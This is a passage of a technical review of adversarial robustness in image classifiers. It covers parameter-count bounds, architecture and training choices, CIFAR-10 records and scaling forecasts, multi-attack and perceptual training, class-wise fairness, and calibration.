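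L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting the examples without smoothness takes only about n parameters. A smooth fit requires far more than nd parameters, according to More and colleagues' summary of the theorem.

The proof uses a counting argument. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, as high-dimensional Gaussian data do, so a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. At a random input, the function differs noticeably from its average with probability about e^(−d/L²). Fitting n noisy labels takes about n such deviations, so any given function fits them all with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions. For one of them to fit the data, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

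For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 training images × 3,072 input dimensions, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million weights and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, so commonly used networks fall both below and above this figure. The comparison is rough because the theorem doesn't specify the constants, and because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than 3,072.

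The law covers only models that fit their training labels more closely than the label noise should allow. A network that sees hundreds of millions of generated images once or twice each may never fit them that closely. The law also assumes isoperimetry, and the known bound without it is much weaker. More and colleagues cite a version for arbitrary bounded data in which L must grow like n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so practically no constraint. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile.

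### Depth, width and activation functions

Making a standard network larger improves robustness little when the training data stay the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find which design choices matter, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 multiplied the number of weights by seven but raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.80%.

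These networks process an image in three stages. Each stage has a depth, the number of blocks, and a width, a multiplier for the number of channels. Huang and colleagues held computation fixed and varied depth as a share of depth plus width. Robust accuracy peaked at a share of about 70% and fell quickly beyond it. The WideResNet-70-16 has 11 blocks and a width of 16 in every stage, so its share is only 41%. Networks also did better with a smaller final stage.

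Huang and colleagues combined these proportions with a redesigned block. The largest resulting network reached 56.29% with about the same computation as the WideResNet-70-16 and just over half its weights. The smallest still outperformed the WideResNet-70-16, reaching 54.42% with about an eighth of the computation.

Some components improve ordinary networks but reduce robustness. Squeeze-and-excitation, a layer that rescales channels according to the image, usually improves accuracy on clean images. In its standard form, the layer lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points, but it raised robust accuracy by 0.88 points after Huang and colleagues added a connection that bypasses it.

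The evidence on smooth activation functions is mixed. Earlier researchers argued that smooth replacements for ReLU, such as SiLU and GELU, give the training attack better gradients. Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each function and found that the smooth ones gave no benefit in most cases with a basic training recipe, but that SiLU did better than ReLU with a stronger recipe. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports robust accuracy of 47.77% for a ResNet-18 with ReLU, 48.54% with SiLU and 49.12% with GELU. These differences are smaller than the effect of weight decay that Pang and colleagues measured, so a comparison that does not tune weight decay could easily pick the wrong function.

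### Transformers on small images

WideResNets held the CIFAR-10 records for years, while transformers led on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to compare, whereas a convolutional network such as a WideResNet applies the same small filters everywhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues attributed the difference between the datasets to a shortage of data. Their mid-sized transformer had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and 73.77% when 90% of the training mix was generated images.

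The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered. The transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, but 94.35% with a newer optimizer called Lion. A WideResNet-28-10 gained almost nothing from the change. Earlier comparisons that used the WideResNet settings for both designs would have put transformers at a disadvantage.

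With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, the mid-sized transformer had 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many weights. A larger transformer reached 72.17%, and extending its training to 10,000 epochs raised this to 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Longer training thus improved accuracy under attack more than the change of architecture did.

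### Distillation from robust teachers

Devices with little memory cannot run the largest robust networks, but they can run a small student network trained on a robust teacher's soft labels. Lee and Chung found that teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to produce students with lower AutoAttack accuracy.

Two teachers were compared using five distillation methods. With a very large network by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues as the teacher, the students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their robust accuracy had fallen 7.23 points from its peak during training. With a smaller teacher, they averaged 50.59% and the decline was 0.53 points. The larger teacher was much more confident on the images that small networks cannot learn robustly. Its predictions on these images had an average entropy of 0.059, compared with 1.882 for the smaller teacher. Entropy measures how evenly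 a prediction is spread over the classes, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.303.

Lee and Chung explain the failure with a two-layer network trained on images that each contain one of two robust features. The student cannot represent the second feature. If the teacher is confident on images with that feature, the student can match it only by memorizing the random noise in them. An attacker can exploit the weights that respond to this noise, so the student's robust error stays close to one half. If the teacher is uncertain on those images, the student does not need to memorize the noise, and its robust error approaches zero.

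The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the confident teacher's student got steadily worse, while the other student did not. But a teacher that is unsure about hard images may give softer labels in general, and soft labels reduce robust overfitting by themselves. The gain over simpler methods is also modest. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% on a ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, about the same as the better teacher's students averaged, though the best of the five methods reached 52.73%.

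### ImageNet and web-scale data

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, architecture seems to matter more. Amini and colleagues list a large Swin transformer with 59.56% AutoAttack accuracy and 78.92% clean accuracy. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with a more modern design, had 60.28% accuracy, compared with 52.24% for an improved WideResNet. ConvNeXt uses no attention, so modern design may matter more than attention itself. But different groups trained these networks with different recipes, which could account for part of the gap.

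Models trained on far larger collections offer only indirect evidence. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more data. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and the attacks were visible changes of unlimited size, such as masks, corruptions and altered styles. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, slightly outperformed models with about 155 times as much data.

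### The CIFAR-10 record

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, often through very large models from industrial laboratories. Progress was slower without extra images. Huang and colleagues report that the best accuracy in that setting rose from 44.04% to 53.08% with TRADES, then to 60.07% with better augmentation and 61.10% with their own architecture. Generated images account for most of the remaining gain to 71%. The 71% model, by Peng and others, combined a modified WideResNet with the training recipe of Wang and others.

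| Year | Model | Generated images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| 2021 | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 100 million | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and others | 50 million | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and others | 50 million | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 50 million | 74.97% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the 73.71% model | 300 million | 75.28% |

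The model in the last row was apparently still at the top of the leaderboard in 2026, since the most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* that year had the same clean accuracy (93.6%).

MeanSparse changes a trained network without retraining it. Amini and colleagues first record the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training set. They then insert a step before every activation function to replace values close to the channel's mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0 and all others pass unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about clean images, but an attacker can exploit them. The method also raised the Swin transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost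 no loss of clean accuracy.

Replacing a range of values with a constant also sets the gradient there to zero, so some of the gain could be gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and offer several checks. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changing the values MeanSparse would block, which reduced accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still two points above the original network. MeanSparse gave no robustness at 8/255 to an ordinarily trained network, which strong masking would probably have made look robust.

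These checks make it unlikely that the gain is entirely illusory, but the adaptive attack covered only the ResNet-18, and the record model improved by just 1.57 points. A stronger test would attack the record model but ignore the added step when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did against input filters.

### A scaling law with data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could take the existing approach. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Seven versions of the image generator supplied data of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. For a network with N weights, D training images and an FID of F, their main formula for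 the test loss is equivalent to

loss = A/N^a + B(1 + F)^u/D^b + E(1 + F)^v.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third does not depend on either, so it sets a floor. Lower-quality images raise the floor and change how much each additional image helps. With perfect images, F is zero and the floor is E.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, a and b to 40 runs on their best images, then fitted u and v to runs on three other sets. The formula also predicted the results on two sets they had left out. It puts the floor of the TRADES loss at 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and at 0.48 for perfect images. A separate fit converts the loss to accuracy.

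Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of images. For a fixed number of operations, the formula gives the best split between network size and number of images. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much computation would allow about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many images.

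By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and others was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation. The record model, a WideResNet-94-16, took more than 10^21 operations. It processed 500 million generated images, drawn with repeats from a set of 300 million, along with some real images.

The extrapolated curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024.

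### Images that no longer fit their labels

The human figure comes from the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated the record model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labeled the originals, and their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images.

To estimate human accuracy on the full test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the model had labelled correctly. This gave an average of 90.46% for the three people. GPT-4, which got 44.12% of the other 2,629 images right, would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

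An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the model. In the rest, no clear object remained. Without the invalid images, the record model's accuracy would be 79.49% and estimated human accuracy would be 96.46%.

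An attack on an ordinary network usually leaves the picture looking the same to a person. A robust network relies more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and others, who found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily. As networks become more robust, the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the label becomes less reliable.

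### Testing the ceiling argument

The case for a ceiling near 90% depends on four premises:

- The fitted curve holds far beyond the runs used to fit it.
- Future training follows much the same recipe.
- The loss that remains at the floor comes from attacked images that no longer fit their labels.
- No classifier can give those images their original labels.

The formula for operations puts the largest run used in the fit at about 2.5 × 10^20 operations and the smallest at about a thousandth of that. The estimate of 10^30 operations extrapolates to about four billion times the largest run. The record model supports the curve only slightly beyond the fitted range.

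Whether the loss is predicted to plateau also depends on the type of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. Two include a floor, estimated at 0.55 and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76. The third is a simple power law without a floor, and for the same images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which is below both floors. The three predictions are close enough to guide the next training run, but only the formulas with a floor predict that progress will stop.

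Such a forecast assumes a fixed recipe, and an earlier study shows how quickly a change of recipe can overtake it. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with at most one million generated images, and fitted the best AutoAttack accuracy to a power of the computation used. The exponent was only 0.01, so ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%. Their formula has no plateau, but at this rate going from 60% to 90% would take more than 17 tenfold increases in computation.

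The best network in the earlier study had 60.14% accuracy. The record model of Bartoldson and colleagues used roughly 30 times as much computation as that study's largest network. The power law predicts about 62% accuracy at that scale, but the model reached 73.71%, largely because it was trained on far more and better generated images. Part of the gap may come from the earlier group's training code. When the group reproduced one published setup, it reached 59.92%, while the original paper had reported 63.58%.

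Both studies concluded that computation alone is an inefficient route to robustness, but they share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, so they are not fully independent. Bartoldson and colleagues treat their forecast as a reason to look for better algorithms and architectures. The gains so far are small compared with the reduction still needed. Huang and colleagues' redesign cut computation by a factor of about eight, and it would take ten successive cuts of that size to bring 10^30 operations down to about 10^21.

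Bartoldson and colleagues argue that invalid images cause the predicted plateau, and they take as support that the plateau and the human estimate are both close to 90%. But the 727 invalid images are only 7.3% of the test set, so they alone would put the ceiling at about 93%. The remaining human errors were on images that counted as valid, some of which are probably hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels.

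The study also used only three human raters, who knew its purpose. No one checked the 7,371 images that the model got right. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool this network, so some of those images might also have an invalid version within the budget. If so, the true ceiling for human-like perception is lower than the estimate, though more careful raters could raise the estimate.

The 90% figure is better read as an estimate of how well a classifier that sees as people do would score on this benchmark than as a limit on every possible classifier. A model might recover the original label from traces that people do not notice. Yang and colleagues' measurements show that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are too far apart for their allowed changes to overlap. Some function therefore labels every allowed version of those images correctly, including versions that look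 like another class to a person. No known training method finds such a function for new images, and it would have to disagree with human judgment on the invalid versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. But their list comes from attacks on a single network, and an attack on another network would alter the same photographs differently. A fair test would need either people to check the attacked images for each new model or an attack that always preserves the label.

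## Robustness to attacks not used in training

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from tests that allow the same changes as the training attack. A real attack can differ from the training attack in four ways. The mildest is a better search within the same budget, which is why accuracy is usually a little lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The attacker can also use a larger budget, keep the change small under a different norm, or make a change that no norm describes well, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colors, adding fog or covering part of it with a patch.

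### How far protection carries

Protection fades gradually as the attack budget grows beyond the one used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% at that budget and 28.09% at 12/255. Changing the budget can also change how models rank. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from RobustBench's usual ℓ2 budget shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five places.

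Other kinds of change are harder to resist. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack each and tested them on four. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the color attack replaces colors with similar ones. The last column shows the share of images that each network classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial | Color | All four |
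|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Color | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network resists the color attack well, the ℓ2 attack partly and the spatial attack hardly at all. Transfer between two attacks also depends on which one is used in training. ℓ∞ training gives 54.5% accuracy under the color attack, while color training gives only 8.5% under the ℓ∞ attack.

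In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels. A network trained without adversarial examples had 5.9% accuracy under this attack, and ℓ∞ adversarial training raised this to only about 9%.

The closest results for patches and fog come from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019). In one test, an attacker could repaint a three-pixel border around each CIFAR-10 image, about a third of the picture. The error rate was 96.7% for an ordinary network and 79.6% for an ℓ∞-trained one. In another test, without an attacker, common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog raised the ordinary network's error from 7.4% to 12.3% and the ℓ∞-trained network's from 18.3% to 19.6%. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to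 corruption, but the ordinary network was still more accurate. All these error rates exclude images that the network rejected for low confidence.

### Training on several attacks at once

One response is to train on every attack of concern. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. The average strategy minimizes the mean of the losses under all the attacks, and the maximum strategy minimizes only the largest loss. If an image has a loss of 0.4 under one attack and 1.6 under another, the average strategy tries to reduce the mean of 1.0, and the maximum strategy tries to reduce only the 1.6. Both strategies run every attack on each image, so the computation spent on attacks grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

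Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both of two particular attacks. Their proof uses the two-class model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong, usually correct feature and many weak features that average η times the label. As in that model, the first attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, which is enough to reverse only the weak features. The second has a budget of 2 under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. This is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but not to reverse all the weak ones, which would require a budget of 600 with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03.

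Inputs from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as inputs from class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features lean toward −1. A classifier therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of input, and its error rates on them add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

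The conflict is much milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255 had 66.2% under its own. A single network that matched both accuracies could classify at most 66.2% of images correctly under both attacks. The maximum strategy reached 61.1% and the average strategy 59.4%.

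MNIST gave a worse result because of gradient masking. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks there learns to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so PGD does not find the attack. The networks trained on all three norms also ignored values below a threshold, and they had only about 50% accuracy once the tests included gradient-free attacks.

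An attacker can also combine attacks that the network was trained on separately. Tramèr and Boneh split the perturbation budget between a smaller rotation and weaker ℓ∞ noise, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes multi-steepest descent, which builds a single perturbation using several norms. At each PGD step, it computes one candidate step each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The search can therefore switch norms between steps, whereas the maximum strategy compares the attacks for each norm only after they finish.

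In 2022, Croce and Hein proposed a method that takes less compute. They briefly fine-tune a network that is already robust to one norm, using one attack per step and choosing attacks more often when the network is less robust to them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown rewards. An attack gets a higher score if the loss under it has been falling quickly and if training on it has coincided with lower losses under other attacks. Rarely chosen attacks get a bonus so that they are chosen again and their scores stay current.

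Small networks were fine-tuned for ten epochs on 21 attacks: three norm-bounded attacks, a perceptual attack, and 17 others such as snow, fog and JPEG compression. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is a weighted average over attacks, with half the weight on the three norm-bounded attacks, and time is averaged over three datasets.

| Choice of attack | Clean | Robust, average | Time (seconds) |
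|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 33.51% | – |
| Random | 84.62% | 51.41% | 2,387 |
| Croce and Hein | 83.56% | 51.50% | 2,391 |
| Bandit | 85.26% | 51.79% | 2,408 |
| All attacks, average loss | 84.56% | 51.46% | 47,241 |

Using one attack per step takes about 95% less time and loses nothing on this measure. How the attack is chosen matters much less. The bandit's robust accuracy exceeds that of random choice by about as much as repeated runs vary, though the gap was clearer on the SVHN house numbers (57.76% against 55.91%). Averages can also hide a complete failure against one attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model by choosing randomly among four attacks, it classified only 0.7% of images correctly under all four, compared with 21.4% for the maximum strategy.

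### Methods aimed at unseen attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm with a measure closer to human vision. To compute this perceptual distance between two images, they run both through a neural network, rescale the activations in each layer and take the Euclidean distance between the results. To test the measure, they showed people pairs of original and attacked images for one second each and asked whether the two differed. Across attacks, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

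Attacks that are about equally noticeable can have very different ℓ2 or ℓ∞ sizes, so a norm budget large enough to cover them all would make training fail. The perceptual distances of these attacks are similar, so one moderate budget can cover most of them. Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst image within that budget. The table compares it with the multi-attack strategies on the same four attacks as before, none of which were used in perceptual training.

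| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Color | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four attacks | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Maximum of four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, distance from the trained network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

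Perceptual training also took a quarter as long as the average and maximum strategies. But the AlexNet version's clean accuracy was 15 points lower than with ℓ∞ training, and the strongest perceptual attack still reduced its accuracy to 9.8%.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal bounded the extra loss under an unknown, broader attack by a constant times the network's variation under that attack. Variation is the average over images of the largest distance between the network's outputs on any two versions of the same image that the attack allows. Training can't measure variation under an unknown attack, but it can reduce variation under the known one, which helps if the two rise and fall together. They proved that the two are linked for linear models under norm attacks, and found a roughly linear relationship between them across 315 checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks.

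One method searches for two perturbations that push the model's outputs as far apart as possible and adds that distance to the loss as a penalty. With ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the spatial attack combined with the attack used in training from 0.76% to 34.40%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. With ℓ∞ training, the same measure rose from 4.38% to 18.62%, and clean accuracy fell by ten points. The penalty worked best when added to perceptual training with a smaller budget, where the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9% and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

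Stutz and colleagues let the model abstain when its confidence is low. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to be confident up to the edge of the perturbation budget but doesn't constrain its confidence beyond that. Their confidence-calibrated version lowers the target confidence as the perturbation grows. The target gives the correct label a weight of (1 − s)¹⁰, where s is the share of the budget used, and spreads the rest evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on the clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and 10% at the full budget. This is meant to keep confidence low beyond the budget too. At test time the model rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

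| CIFAR-10 attack | Error, adversarial training | Error, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| Up to 10 pixels | 72.3% | 23.0% |
| Border | 79.6% | 66.1% |

Both networks could reject inputs. The method helped greatly against attacks in other norms, but it failed against attacks with twice the perturbation budget used in training, where low confidence was supposed to carry over most directly. The measure doesn't count a rejection as an error, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can succeed without raising the measured error.

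The calibrated network's error may also be higher than measured. On SVHN, the best single attack caused 23.6% error, while combining seven attacks with many restarts caused 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the calibrated network's larger gap as a sign that it is harder to attack, but the gap also suggests that more searching would find more errors.

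### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types were three attacks bounded by different norms, a color attack, two spatial attacks, two attacks on JPEG-compressed images and a perceptual attack. Some attacks are harder than others, so each score is the model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. A model scores 50 if its accuracy is 30% and the ResNet-18's is 60%.

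The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every model's accuracy therefore fell to 3.3% or lower under at least one attack, well below the 10% that random guessing would give. The test was severe, with attack strengths far beyond the usual budgets, up to about 25/255 for ℓ∞. But it was possible to resist the attacks, since the specialists did at least 30 times better on each model's worst attack.

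Some common practices from single-attack training did not consistently improve robustness to attacks not used in training. In tests with perceptual training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and the decline came entirely from the elastic attack, which warps the image.

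### A list of patches or more general features

Adversarial training can be seen as patching a list of known attacks or as teaching features that are robust to changes in general. MultiRobustBench gives some support to the second view. The model with the second-highest average score was trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images. It scored 65.44, close to the 67.76 of the top model, which was trained on three norms and also used extra data. Perceptual training with AlexNet even beat spatial training on the spatial attack, by 64.5% to 53.9%.

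A simpler explanation for much of this transfer is that the attacks overlap. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the color attack succeeded on none of the images that had survived the ℓ∞ attack. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to ℓ2 or spatial changes were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack, so perceptual training had already covered most of the "unseen" attacks.

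Attacks that overlap little with the training attack are a better test, and adversarial training helps only slightly against them. ℓ∞ training raised accuracy from zero to 4.8% under the spatial attack and by about three points under rotation. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, the features that resist one attack are exactly the ones another attack can reverse. The patch view therefore better describes worst-case security, as long as a "patch" means a whole region of possible changes and not a single attack procedure. The general-features view better describes average performance.

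### Updating defenses as new attacks appear

If no training run covers every attack, a developer can update the model whenever someone discovers a new one. Dai and others proposed this approach as continual adaptive robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 version that adds a penalty on the network's class scores to help it stay robust to earlier attacks. Tests of this version covered more than 100 combinations of attacks, all from a fixed list, so the results do not show how it would handle a new kind of attack.

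Forgetting is the main technical difficulty in updating a network to resist new attacks. When Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust network on one attack after another, for three epochs each, the losses in accuracy across all attacks outweighed the gains. Fine-tuning on most of the snow-like and blur-like attacks reduced robustness to the norm attacks. Each update therefore has to train on the old attacks again along with the new one, so the number of attacks to cover keeps growing.

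In their experiments, fine-tuning a small network on 21 attacks took about 40 minutes with one attack per step and 13 hours with all attacks at every step. Updating a large model would take far more computation, and each update would also need testing against every earlier attack. Until the update is ready, the deployed model remains vulnerable to the new attack.

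## Effects on fairness, calibration, privacy and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training also affects which classes a model gets right, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how much it reveals about its training data. A modified form of the method can raise ordinary accuracy.

### Uneven accuracy across classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, and an ordinary network has fairly similar accuracy across classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training greatly widens the differences. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255.

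| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Under attack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The two classes that were hardest for the ordinary network lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues explain this with a model in which two classes follow bell curves of different widths. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class is centered at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centered at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The best cutoff for clean inputs is −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard one.

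An attacker who can move every input by 1 effectively shifts the centers to −2 and 2. The easy class's density rises more steeply near the old cutoff, so the shift pushes more of its examples across. The best cutoff therefore moves to −0.34, closer to the hard class. Under attack, this reduces the easy class's error from 11.0% to 4.8% but raises the hard class's from 8.3% to 12.1%. The average error, which is all that training minimizes, falls from 9.6% to 8.5%. On clean inputs, the easy class's error falls to 0.4% and the hard class's rises to 4.7%.

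The model explains the growing gap but not the whole effect, because even the car class lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Similarity between classes probably matters too, since a small change can more easily make a cat look like a dog than like a ship. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models by how far their confidence in the correct class exceeded their confidence in any other. The weakest class was "cat" in 13 models and "dog" in the other four, although the models were trained with many different methods.

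Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models treat classes less equally, but this depends on the measure. The gap between the best and worst classes grew from 0.20 in an older model by Rice and colleagues to 0.33 in the model at the top of their list, mainly because all the scores rose. The ratio of the best class's score to the worst's fell from 7.5 to 2.2, and the top model's score for "cat" was about nine times the older model's.

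Several methods try to protect the weakest class. Fair Robust Learning (FRL; Xu and colleagues) gives classes with high error more weight and a larger training budget. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces ABSLD, which trains a student on a robust teacher's soft labels and sharpens those labels for classes where the student does badly. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. RSLAD is a distillation method without the class adjustment, and WAT trains for the worst class directly.

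| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| FRL | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| WAT | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.00% |

RSLAD is the best comparison for ABSLD because both train with a teacher model. ABSLD's class adjustment raised accuracy on the worst class by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, so those classes still had almost no protection.

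Regularizing hard examples is an alternative to supervising hard classes more strongly. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that this regularization improved robustness on both the five easiest and the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes.

### Confidence on clean and attacked inputs

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its answers are right when it reports 80% confidence. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the standard measure, expected calibration error. To calculate this error, we group predictions by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 40 have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy.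 The calibration error is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

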